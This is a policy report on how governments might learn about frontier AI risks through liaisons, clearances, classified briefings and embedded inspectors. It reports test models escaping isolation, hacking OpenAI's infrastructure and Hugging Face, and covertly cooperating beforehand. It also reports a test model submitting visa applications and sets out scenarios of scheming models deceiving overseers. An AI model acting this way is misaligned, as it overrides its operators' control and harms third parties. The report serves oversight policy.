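# Government liaisons, security clearances and classified briefings at frontier AI companies

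## Why governments know little about frontier AI, and how official secrecy works

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The few companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. Governments buy their products and sometimes test their models, but neither the United States nor Britain requires a licence to train or release one. Several think tanks, researchers and AI companies have proposed placing government staff inside frontier developers, giving key employees security clearances, and exchanging secret threat information. Defence contractors have worked under similar arrangements for decades, but these are harder to apply to frontier developers because most of what they know never belonged to the government.

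### What each side can see

Government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons, and the early internet grew out of research that the Pentagon paid for, so officials knew both technologies first-hand. Private companies developed modern AI. The United States houses 74.4 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and private companies own almost 94 per cent of that share, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Egan, Michaels and Withers, who wrote the study, call the result a "public problem in private hands". The government is responsible for protecting the country, but the people who know what a model can do and how it fails work for the companies.

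Governments know least about internal models, the ones a company uses or tests itself but has not released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers will always have the most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and may never release some. They reason that a model that can do AI research is worth most to a company while its rivals lack it, which gives the company a motive to keep it to itself. A government that watches only public releases would then learn about the most advanced models late or not at all. This was a forecast, and Stix and colleagues concede that outsiders know very little about how companies use their own systems.

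Governments also know things that companies don't. Intelligence agencies intercept communications, recruit informants and follow a hacking group across many victims, while a company mainly sees the traces left on its own network. Governments also hold secret technical knowledge. Since early 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, has helped Anthropic assess its models for nuclear risks. Anthropic could hardly do this alone, because much of the information needed to tell a dangerous answer about weapon design from a merely wrong one is secret.

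A 2023 break-in at OpenAI shows how AI companies and governments can each lack information the other has. An intruder got into the company's internal messaging system and exposed details of AI system designs, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's executives had believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and had not told the FBI. They may well have been right. But the company could not compare its evidence with what intelligence agencies knew about foreign hackers, and the agencies could not offer help because they had not heard about the break-in. The Cipher Brief article also warns that Chinese hackers who target internal models could end up knowing more about advanced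 American AI than American officials do, though it gives no evidence that this has happened.

AI companies know about attackers as well as their own models, so their knowledge overlaps with that of governments. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that these companies hold valuable threat intelligence (information about who is attacking or misusing a system, how, and with what aim), and that Microsoft and OpenAI already work together to monitor attacks. Both sides also have reasons to withhold information. Companies fear that disclosing capabilities will help competitors and that disclosing incidents will damage their reputations. Agencies fear that a warning will reveal how they got the information.

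### Liaison, clearance, briefing

A liaison is a government employee whom an agency assigns to one company to carry information between the two. Liaisons cannot give orders and see only what the company agrees to show them. A resident inspector also works at the company but has a right to examine its work and a duty to report on it, which asks much more of a private firm.

A security clearance is a government decision that it can trust a person with secret information up to a stated level. A classified briefing is a meeting or document in which cleared people receive information whose disclosure the government restricts by law. A clearance does not itself give an employee any secret information, and an employee can hold one for years without receiving any.

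Testing a model covers only what the testers thought to check, in the version the company gave them, during the weeks they had it. A liaison might hear about things that tests don't cover, such as a theft, a training run that behaved strangely, or a plan to give a model wider access inside the company. However, a second team can repeat a test, which it can't do with a liaison's impression of a meeting.

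Anyone can read a published safety report, but the company decides what it contains and when it comes out. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do. Egan and colleagues recount that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a brief document three weeks after the launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after the launch. Public reports also cannot contain secrets, so a government cannot use one to tell a company which foreign intelligence service is trying to infiltrate it.

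A licensing system lets a regulator refuse permission, a power that none of the three measures gives anyone. The US government has so far avoided licensing. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) offers developers a voluntary way to show the government their strongest hacking-capable models before release, and states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing.

### The American rules of secrecy

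Most American secrecy rules come from executive orders, so a new president can rewrite much of the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have set policy more regularly. The relevant order is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

It creates three levels, which differ in the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak:

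| Level | Expected harm to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | damage |
| Secret | serious damage |
| Top Secret | exceptionally grave damage |

The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies, and if there is significant doubt about whether to classify at all, the information stays unclassified. A few senior officials may also create special access programmes, above the ordinary levels, for exceptionally vulnerable information. These programmes admit only a small number of people. Formally admitting someone to a restricted subject is called a read-in.

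People can see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a "need-to-know". A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to everything marked Top Secret. The executive branch decides who has a need-to-know, and the test is whether the person requires the information to perform or assist in a lawful governmental function. The head of security at a frontier developer may want to know who is attacking the company, but does not meet this test until an official decides that telling the company serves a government purpose. Agencies must also establish the need before they start the clearance process, so a company cannot have its staff cleared just in case.

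In an emergency, when there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for access. The agency must limit how much it discloses and to how many people, and the information stays classified.

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials with written delegated authority may make the initial decision to classify information. Anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, so a cleared engineer's notes from a Secret briefing are usually Secret too. Declassification is mainly up to the official who made the original decision, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority. A leak does not declassify information, so even if a newspaper prints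 the contents of a briefing, the people who attended still may not confirm them.

The Obama administration's order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. People with authorised access may challenge a classification they think improper and appeal to a panel of several agencies, and the rules forbid retribution against them. In principle, this protects a cleared company employee who suspects that an agency is hiding an embarrassing finding about a model, but the employee would have to use official channels and could not go to the press.

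US officials may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. What a developer learns about its own model, in its own building and with its own money, ordinarily meets none of these tests. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which has stricter rules. Companies therefore withhold most of what they keep from the government by commercial choice, and a chief executive could decide to disclose it at any time. An official who discloses classified information without authority, however, risks prosecution. Security clearances help the government share classified information with companies, but they do little to make companies share what they know, except that a company may talk more freely to officials who have something to offer in return.

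### Clearing a person and clearing a company

A personal clearance lets an employee hear or read classified information, often in a government building, but not take it back to the office. Nobody may remove it from official premises without authorisation, and anyone who sends it outside the executive branch must ensure that it gets protection equivalent to the government's own. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company as a whole may hold or use classified information. Without one, a developer can send ten cleared engineers to a briefing but cannot store the slides. Officials assess who owns and controls the company as well as its physical and network security.

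Under the order, an agency that receives classified information from another agency may generally pass it to a "U.S. entity" without asking the originator, as long as the recipients meet the access conditions and no marking forbids it. Private companies count as U.S. entities when they serve as part of the nation's critical infrastructure, but it is debatable whether frontier developers do. The Cipher Brief article proposes that the president settle this by designating AI and advanced computing as a separate critical infrastructure sector.

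### What a cleared person promises

The nondisclosure agreement is a short contract called Standard Form 312, which the government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reprints for the people who must sign it. Signers promise never to give classified information to anyone without first confirming that the recipient may have it, to ask when they are unsure whether something is classified, and to return material on demand. They also assign to the government any money they earn from an unauthorised disclosure. The promise has no end date, so it still applies after signers leave the job, after their clearance ends and even if the company closes.

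Day to day, official secrecy limits what employees of a frontier developer can tell each other. A security chief who learns in a classified briefing that a particular group is targeting the company is not allowed to tell an uncleared colleague, even one who runs the system under attack.

The form allows for whistleblowing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2013) announced a change to the form's tenth section to match a 2012 law that strengthened protection for federal employees who disclose evidence of waste, fraud or abuse. An AI company's employees are not federal employees and would have to look for protection in other laws. The administrative penalties in the executive order are also limited to certain groups, namely government staff, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. A briefed employee of a developer with no such tie to the government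 would be bound mainly by the signed form and the criminal law.

### British equivalents

Britain also has three levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, but they do not match the American ones. OFFICIAL covers nearly all routine government business, most of which an American agency would leave unclassified. People who work regularly with SECRET material normally need Security Check clearance, and those with frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material need Developed Vetting, a more intrusive inquiry that includes a long interview. As in the United States, people with clearance may see only what they need to know. Companies that hold material at SECRET or above on their own premises need a Facility Security Clearance, still often called by its old name, List X. A larger difference from the American system is that the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies whether or not a person has signed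 anything. It covers officials, contractors and people to whom an official has entrusted protected information in confidence, which would probably include a briefed employee of an AI company.

### The agencies involved

Five bodies come up repeatedly in the proposals, and none has a general power to make a frontier developer admit an official or show an unreleased model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It works with companies voluntarily. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The older name is still more familiar. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according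 to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. A policy that Trump signed in June 2026 designates the agency's director as national manager for those networks (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The director also decides which AI models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409. The agency's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, works with companies to protect AI systems from foreign theft and tampering. It can advise companies but not regulate them.

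The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies and can set policy on who receives intelligence. The director can also order the declassification of intelligence about sources and methods, after consulting the agency it came from. In October 2026 the president chose the current director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

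The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security and helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but its work with AI companies relies mostly on guidance and voluntary information sharing.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and studies their risks. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Parliament has given it no power to demand access to models, so it gets access to unreleased ones only when a company agrees.

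## The proposals and what each is meant to catch

A designer first has to choose which danger the arrangement should reveal, because evidence of each appears in a different place. The proposals mostly concern theft of a model, misuse of a model by outsiders, a sudden jump in what a model can do, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. An intelligence briefing may be a company's only way to learn of a planned theft, but it would be almost no help in detecting a model that misbehaves in the company's own test environment.

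### Theft

Thieves would mainly want a model's weights, the numbers from training that let anyone with enough computing power run the model. In a submission to the White House on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) argued that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage American export controls, because the thief would get a model trained on chips that the controls are supposed to keep out of reach.

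Intelligence agencies have a better chance than companies of seeing a theft coming, since thieves plan it outside the company. A classified briefing is meant to get the warning to an employee who has both a clearance and the authority to change the company's defences. CSET points out that when a warning would expose its source, agencies can still share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities.

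It is less clear how much the agencies know about threats to AI companies in particular. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a May 2026 playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, still asked for a dedicated team to track it. These requests suggest that coverage was limited, but they concern foreign AI programmes more than hacking groups, which the agencies have followed for much longer.

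The company is the first to see some thefts, such as distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The outsider can collect those answers through ordinary customer accounts. The company sees the queries, and an agency may be able to tell it who is behind the accounts. Neither the company nor the agency is well placed to spot an employee who secretly works for a foreign government. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest addressing that problem by giving developers access to the government's programmes for vetting personnel. Vetting alone would not give an employee a clearance.

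### Misuse by outsiders

When somebody uses a company's model to write malicious software or plan an attack, the requests pass through servers that the company or its partners run, so the company usually has the first evidence. But it may not know what the evidence means. A string of questions about a pathogen could come from a student, or from a member of a group that an agency has watched for years. Anthropic therefore asked for channels through which companies and agencies could tell each other about malicious uses of AI models, especially by foreign actors, in addition to sharing the usual data about hackers.

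A company can send such a warning without any cleared employees, but clearances matter when the agency wants to reply and explain who the user is.

The government can also contribute its knowledge of weapons without needing intelligence about any particular user. Besides the nuclear assessments of Anthropic's models, CSET describes work by CAISI and the national laboratories that uses classified data to assess whether frontier models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

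None of this works for a model that anyone can download. Anthropic tested DeepSeek R1, a freely downloadable Chinese model, and found that it answered most questions about biological weapons even when the intent was plainly malicious. People who run such a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer, so a liaison at an American company would never hear about them.

### A jump in capability

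Developers learn about a jump in their models' abilities before anyone else, during training or in the first tests afterwards. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found hacking abilities in its model Mythos Preview that it judged too dangerous for public release.

Governments can help confirm and measure a jump in a model's capabilities. According to Anthropic's submission, the company's own tests showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was better than earlier models at parts of biological weapons development. The American and British AI institutes then confirmed the finding in voluntary exercises. A liaison could help at the start of this process by telling the government that a model deserves a closer look, but the testers would still need access to the model.

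If the jump happens at a foreign developer, the government would brief American developers rather than the other way around, provided an agency had seen the jump and was willing to share. Rosen and Covino put Chinese AI about seven to eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to choose measurable signs that the gap is closing, and to agree in advance on a government response, such as tighter export controls.

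A jump could also come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal policy, concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards it. Much of the evidence is in a company's research records, so testing the finished model would not reveal it. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

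### Loss of control

An agency can watch a thief, but loss of control may involve no outsider. Stix and colleagues describe how it could begin with a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company, unaware of this, uses the system for its own AI research, and the system gradually gains access to more computers and data. An agency would have no foreign messages to intercept and no informants to recruit. The early signs would be odd entries in the company's logs or a result that a researcher cannot explain.

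This supports the common view that governments have a lot of intelligence about theft and very little about loss of control, as do the proposals. Rosen and Covino ask the White House to extend CAISI's testing to loss of control, which suggests that the centre was not yet doing enough of it. CSET proposes that the Department of Homeland Security lead preparations for emergencies that start with a loss of control, but adds that the department needs more AI expertise. In Anthropic's March 2025 list of security requests, the item closest to the subject was a proposed government study of how to keep highly autonomous models secure and under control.

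But the company is not always the first to report an incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). According to OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face.

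*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had been cooperating covertly before the attack. OpenAI therefore had the earliest evidence, but the public first heard about the attack from the victim.

A liaison at OpenAI that week would have known only what the company's staff had noticed and chosen to mention. A resident inspector with the right to read the logs would have had a better chance of detecting the attack, provided the inspector knew what to look for. Clearances and classified briefings would have added little, because the missing information was not a government secret. An office that took reports from both developers and victims might have connected the attack to OpenAI sooner, without needing anyone inside the company.

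### Who has asked for what

Few of the proposals call for government staff inside companies. Anthropic's security requests include classified channels and faster clearances but no embedded officials. CSET asks for two-way sharing of threat information and a government body that can receive sensitive information from companies, but not for liaisons or clearances. Egan and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also leave liaisons and clearances out of their main recommendations. Rosen and Covino want classified channels to industry and clearances for a reserve corps of outside experts.

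OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals to the White House a week after Anthropic and favoured a voluntary partnership between the government and the industry. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared in November 2026, is much more demanding. It would place teams of federal examiners at the companies that develop the most advanced models and give the examiners full access to the companies' facilities and models. Wasil and co-authors have also proposed resident inspectors.

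| Proposal | Date | Measure | Danger it addresses | Voluntary or compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Classified and unclassified channels with intelligence agencies; faster clearances | Theft, misuse | Voluntary; compulsory testing if evidence of serious risk emerges |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | General partnership between government and industry | American leadership in AI | Voluntary |
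| CSET | 2025 | Two-way threat sharing; a government body to receive sensitive information | All four | Mostly voluntary; some disclosure by law if companies hold back |
| Mitch and colleagues (RAND) | 2025 | Four models for securing developers | Mainly theft and misuse | One compulsory, three voluntary |
| Egan and colleagues (CNAS) | November 2025 | More information from developers to government; whistleblower protection | Misuse, capability jumps, loss of control | Voluntary, with a plan for compulsion if that fails |
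| Rosen and Covino (IAPS) | May 2026 | Classified channels to industry; tests of internal models | All four | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | CAISI tests before release; regular outside assessments | All four | Compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | October 2026 | Disclosure of how companies use AI to develop models | Capability jumps | Compulsory |
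| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | November 2026 | Federal examiners inside companies | Theft, misuse, loss of control | Compulsory |

The RAND study is the most useful of these for comparing voluntary and compulsory designs. Mitch and colleagues interviewed experts and examined seven sets of American security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Under their strictest model, Congress would impose security standards on high-risk developers. Officials would audit the companies, inspect them in person and try to break into their systems, and could suspend a company's operations. A milder version would apply only to developers that want to sell to the federal government. Another option is for an industry body to certify its own members.

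Under the last RAND model, which relies on voluntary collaboration, companies regulate themselves, and the government offers to share intelligence, help with standards, test defences by attempting break-ins, and vet personnel. Liaisons, clearances and briefings fit most naturally into this model. Mitch and colleagues rate it lowest of the four for security and likely compliance, although it is among the least burdensome for industry. The ratings are judgements drawn from other industries, not measurements. Still, companies can refuse the government's help, and it is hard to see how the model would protect those that do.

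OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint goes further than the company's 2025 proposals. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, and developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded. Developers could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. To cover internal models as well, OpenAI proposes that outside organisations certified by CAISI regularly assess internal use, security and monitoring, and send their findings to CAISI.

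The blueprint would also make companies report serious safety incidents, but only those "involving deployed models". Six weeks later, models in an internal test attacked Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed AI laws and found that "deploy" could usually cover use inside a company. It is less clear whether it covers a model that is still being tested. Anyone designing a reporting rule to catch loss of control should explicitly include tests and internal use.

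An independent clearinghouse would be a body outside the government to which developers send their reports. It could remove trade secrets and pass on the rest to agencies and other developers, and no government staff would be placed in companies. CSET makes a similar proposal, that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could help its members share information and act as a point of contact for security agencies. A company might speak more freely to such a body than to an official who can investigate it. But a clearinghouse would need staff with security clearances to receive classified information from the agencies, and it would know about a misbehaving model only if the developer reported it.

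### What the US government has ordered

On 2 June 2026, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its provisions on frontier models address only the danger of a jump in hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of that ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers where appropriate, so a company without cleared staff might not learn how close its model is to the threshold.

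The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme with developers. A company can ask whether a model under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The company could offer much less than 30 days, and the partners may get the model well before the public does. Under the scheme, a company that never intends to share a model with anyone doesn't have to tell the government that the model exists.

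The order does not ban compulsory licensing, and Congress could still create it. According to Hiscott and colleagues, the White House announced its framework for evaluating frontier models in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check what companies and officials have agreed to. The order also creates an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", a government effort to find and patch software flaws. Its listed tasks do not include collecting reports about developers' own models.

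CAISI separately has voluntary testing agreements with five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Rosen and Covino observed in May that such agreements seemed to cover only models that companies meant to release. If so, they leave out some of the models for which loss of control is the greatest concern. Companies also have to consider where the results might go. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office.

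Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a second directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but one clause comes close to what Anthropic had requested. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced AI, including from malicious distillation. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, help vetting personnel, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and better security for data centres.

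The clause does not mention liaisons or clearances, and it lets the agencies decide what each partnership includes. Another clause makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection, as Anthropic had asked. The memorandum's requirements for controlling AI systems apply mainly to those the government itself uses. It does not require developers to report that an internal model has escaped a test. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the published text may not be the whole policy.

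The deadline for the partnerships was 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce them, name the companies or publish the terms, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge whether the agencies complied. Agencies could have met the deadline with a few modest agreements to exchange information about hackers, so the deadline is not evidence that any company has begun to receive secret intelligence or has had its staff vetted.

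In late September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself. On 4 October he announced Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

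The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and on "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will lead a working group on the September accord.

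Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, has the assignment that matters most for early warning, which is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. That list clearly covers theft and misuse. Loss of control would have to come under "other problems", even though the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no one at the first meeting discussed new laws or rules requiring companies to report.

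## Placing government staff inside a company

The task force's reporting system will work only if a company notices a problem and decides to report it. An official stationed at the company might notice the problem first, or hear about it informally from an engineer. American regulators have kept staff inside nuclear plants and large banks for decades, and a similar program for AI companies could borrow a good deal from theirs. But frontier developers, unlike plants and banks, don't need the government's permission to operate.

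### The proposal for embedded auditors

The idea became a concrete AI policy proposal in July 2024, in *AI Emergency Preparedness* by Wasil, Smith and colleagues. To help the federal government find out about AI emergencies, the paper recommended embedding government auditors in companies whose systems affect national security, interviewing employees regularly, and staffing a hotline with people who would recognise such an emergency.

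The auditors would have privileged access to security-relevant information, attend staff meetings and question employees about safety. For the interviews, officials would talk, perhaps monthly, to researchers at the three to five leading developers, and no one would need to be on site. They would ask about the models' most impressive and most worrying capabilities, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and what the safety plans were. The hotline would serve employees who could not wait for the next interview. The government could set it up cheaply by adding trained staff to an existing line, such as the FBI's for internet crime.

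One of the paper's scenarios ends in loss of control. A company's previous model made its AI research two to three times as fast, and the new one makes it about ten times as fast. Tests show that the new model can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it. It sometimes tries to deceive people or hack its data centre during ordinary work, but the attempts look aimless. Staff adopt its suggestions for improving the company's security without fully understanding them. The safety team asks to slow down, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Within days or months the model far surpasses human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of the mechanisms meant to control it.

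The story contains several signs that a competent embedded auditor should have noticed, although Wasil and colleagues don't work out what one would have seen. Anyone at the research meetings would have learned of the tenfold speed-up. The safety team would probably have told an interviewer that the leaders had refused its request. The auditor might also have heard about the hacking attempts and the security measures that nobody could explain. The company did not have to report most of this. The Biden administration's reporting rules, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered the results of safety tests, so a company could keep quiet about something alarming that a researcher noticed outside those tests.

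The auditor could not have known what the model intended, since the company's own evaluators couldn't tell whether it was lying. The auditor's report might also have led to no action, because national security officials in the scenario have heard of runaway AI research but consider it less urgent than misuse or competition with China.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Wasil and colleagues took their model from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The NRC began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its long-standing policy is to have at least two resident inspectors at each operating site, and more at some sites with several reactors.

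Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations requires a plant's owner to give inspectors a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access" to the site, equivalent to what regular employees have, as long as the inspectors follow the rules on identification, security and radiation. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

The NRC's inspection manual describes a fairly ordinary routine. Residents visit the control room, read the operators' logs and ask why equipment is out of service. They attend the plant's daily planning meeting and walk through parts of the site. They also read new entries in the corrective action programme, a database where employees record anything they find broken or wrong. They spend the rest of their time on scheduled inspections, such as watching a pump test, and do some of this work at night and at weekends.

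Residents report to a supervisor in one of the NRC's regional offices, and the NRC normally publishes their findings every quarter. Residents cannot run the plant or order it to shut down, but the commission can order a shutdown. The plant must separately telephone the NRC about serious events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. A resident can normally stay at one site for up to seven years. The NRC charges the plant's owner for the inspectors' time.

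### Examiners at large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks and assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest. These teams are much bigger than the inspection teams at nuclear reactors. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 70 OCC staff and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase. Federal law lets an OCC examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

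Bank examiners spend most of their time on documents and interviews. They read the risk reports that the bank's managers receive, meet the heads of risk and internal audit, and examine one activity, such as commercial lending, for weeks at a time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) rates each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in danger of failing) and keeps the ratings and examination reports confidential. It generally moves the lead examiner of a large bank to another post after five years.

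Banks can speak fairly freely to examiners because a federal statute preserves legal privilege over what they share. A bank that gives its regulator a confidential memo from its lawyers can still withhold the memo from everyone else. An AI company has no such protection when it talks to CAISI, and its lawyers would probably advise it to keep sensitive documents away from resident government staff until Congress passed a similar law.

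### What carries over to AI

The bank examiner is in some ways a better precedent than the reactor inspector, because the dangers at a frontier developer come largely from decisions, such as how to set up a training run or whether to let a model work unsupervised. But the reactor inspector's daily reading of the fault database would also transfer well, because developers have monitoring systems that flag suspicious behaviour by their models. A resident could start each morning by reading the new alerts.

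A resident inspector at a nuclear plant compares the plant with detailed written requirements. No comparable rulebook exists for training an AI model, so a resident at a developer would have to rely much more on judgement. The workplace is also harder to define than at a reactor, because a developer may train models in data centres that belong to other companies, and its researchers may settle important questions in chat messages. A resident based at headquarters could therefore do little without access to the company's computer systems.

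A reactor operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a national bank needs a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Either would risk its business by refusing to admit inspectors. A frontier AI developer needs no licence, so it can turn inspectors away and continue training models.

### Liaison, inspector or seconded expert

A liaison is the easiest arrangement for companies to accept, because they control what the liaison sees. A liaison may be enough to guard against theft and misuse, but is a weak defence against loss of control.

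A resident inspector can look for evidence that nobody has offered. But employees may become guarded and write less down if an official can read what they write.

A seconded technical expert is a government scientist who works temporarily in one of the company's teams, for example on tests for nuclear risks. Colleagues are likely to talk openly to someone who helps them, and the expert returns to government with knowledge of frontier AI that is hard to get any other way. But the expert takes daily instructions from the company and may have signed its confidentiality agreement, so the government should not count on the expert to warn it of danger. An inspector is therefore the best choice for a capability jump or loss of control, which start inside the company.

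*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* assigns this role to government employees, in teams of federal examiners. Most others who have taken up the idea want private organisations to do the job. In September 2026, after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. They would have desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly expressed support. In early December the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. That pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*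 (Stan, 2026).

Leicht, in *Send Them In*, argues against using government staff. He wants outsiders to sit permanently in the companies' offices and chat channels, but thinks having officials there would be too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in private firms. He also argues that the government lacks the expertise, that agencies are fighting over who controls AI policy, and that researchers would speak less openly around an NSA team. Evaluation groups already have a working relationship with the companies, and whichever agency ends up in control could use them.

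The point about expertise is hard to dispute at present. The point about intrusion is weaker, because Leicht also wants the evaluators to communicate directly with the agencies and to investigate when the White House asks, so a company might notice little difference between them and government staff. Private evaluators depend on the company's goodwill unless the government makes access compulsory. Leicht also accepts that officials would need enough skill to oversee them.

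Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a July 2026 Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Such a body could employ its own inspectors, but companies would pay for it and might help write its rules.

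### The legal right to enter

A contract is the quickest way to place government staff inside a company. CAISI already tests models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government could add a clause about resident staff without waiting for Congress, and the two sides could revise it as they learned what worked. But a company can decline to sign or renew, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. The government would have more leverage if it made access a condition of something companies want, such as large federal contracts.

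A licence condition would be much stronger, as the reactor example shows. But Congress would first have to create a licence for AI, which would be a very large change just to place a few inspectors.

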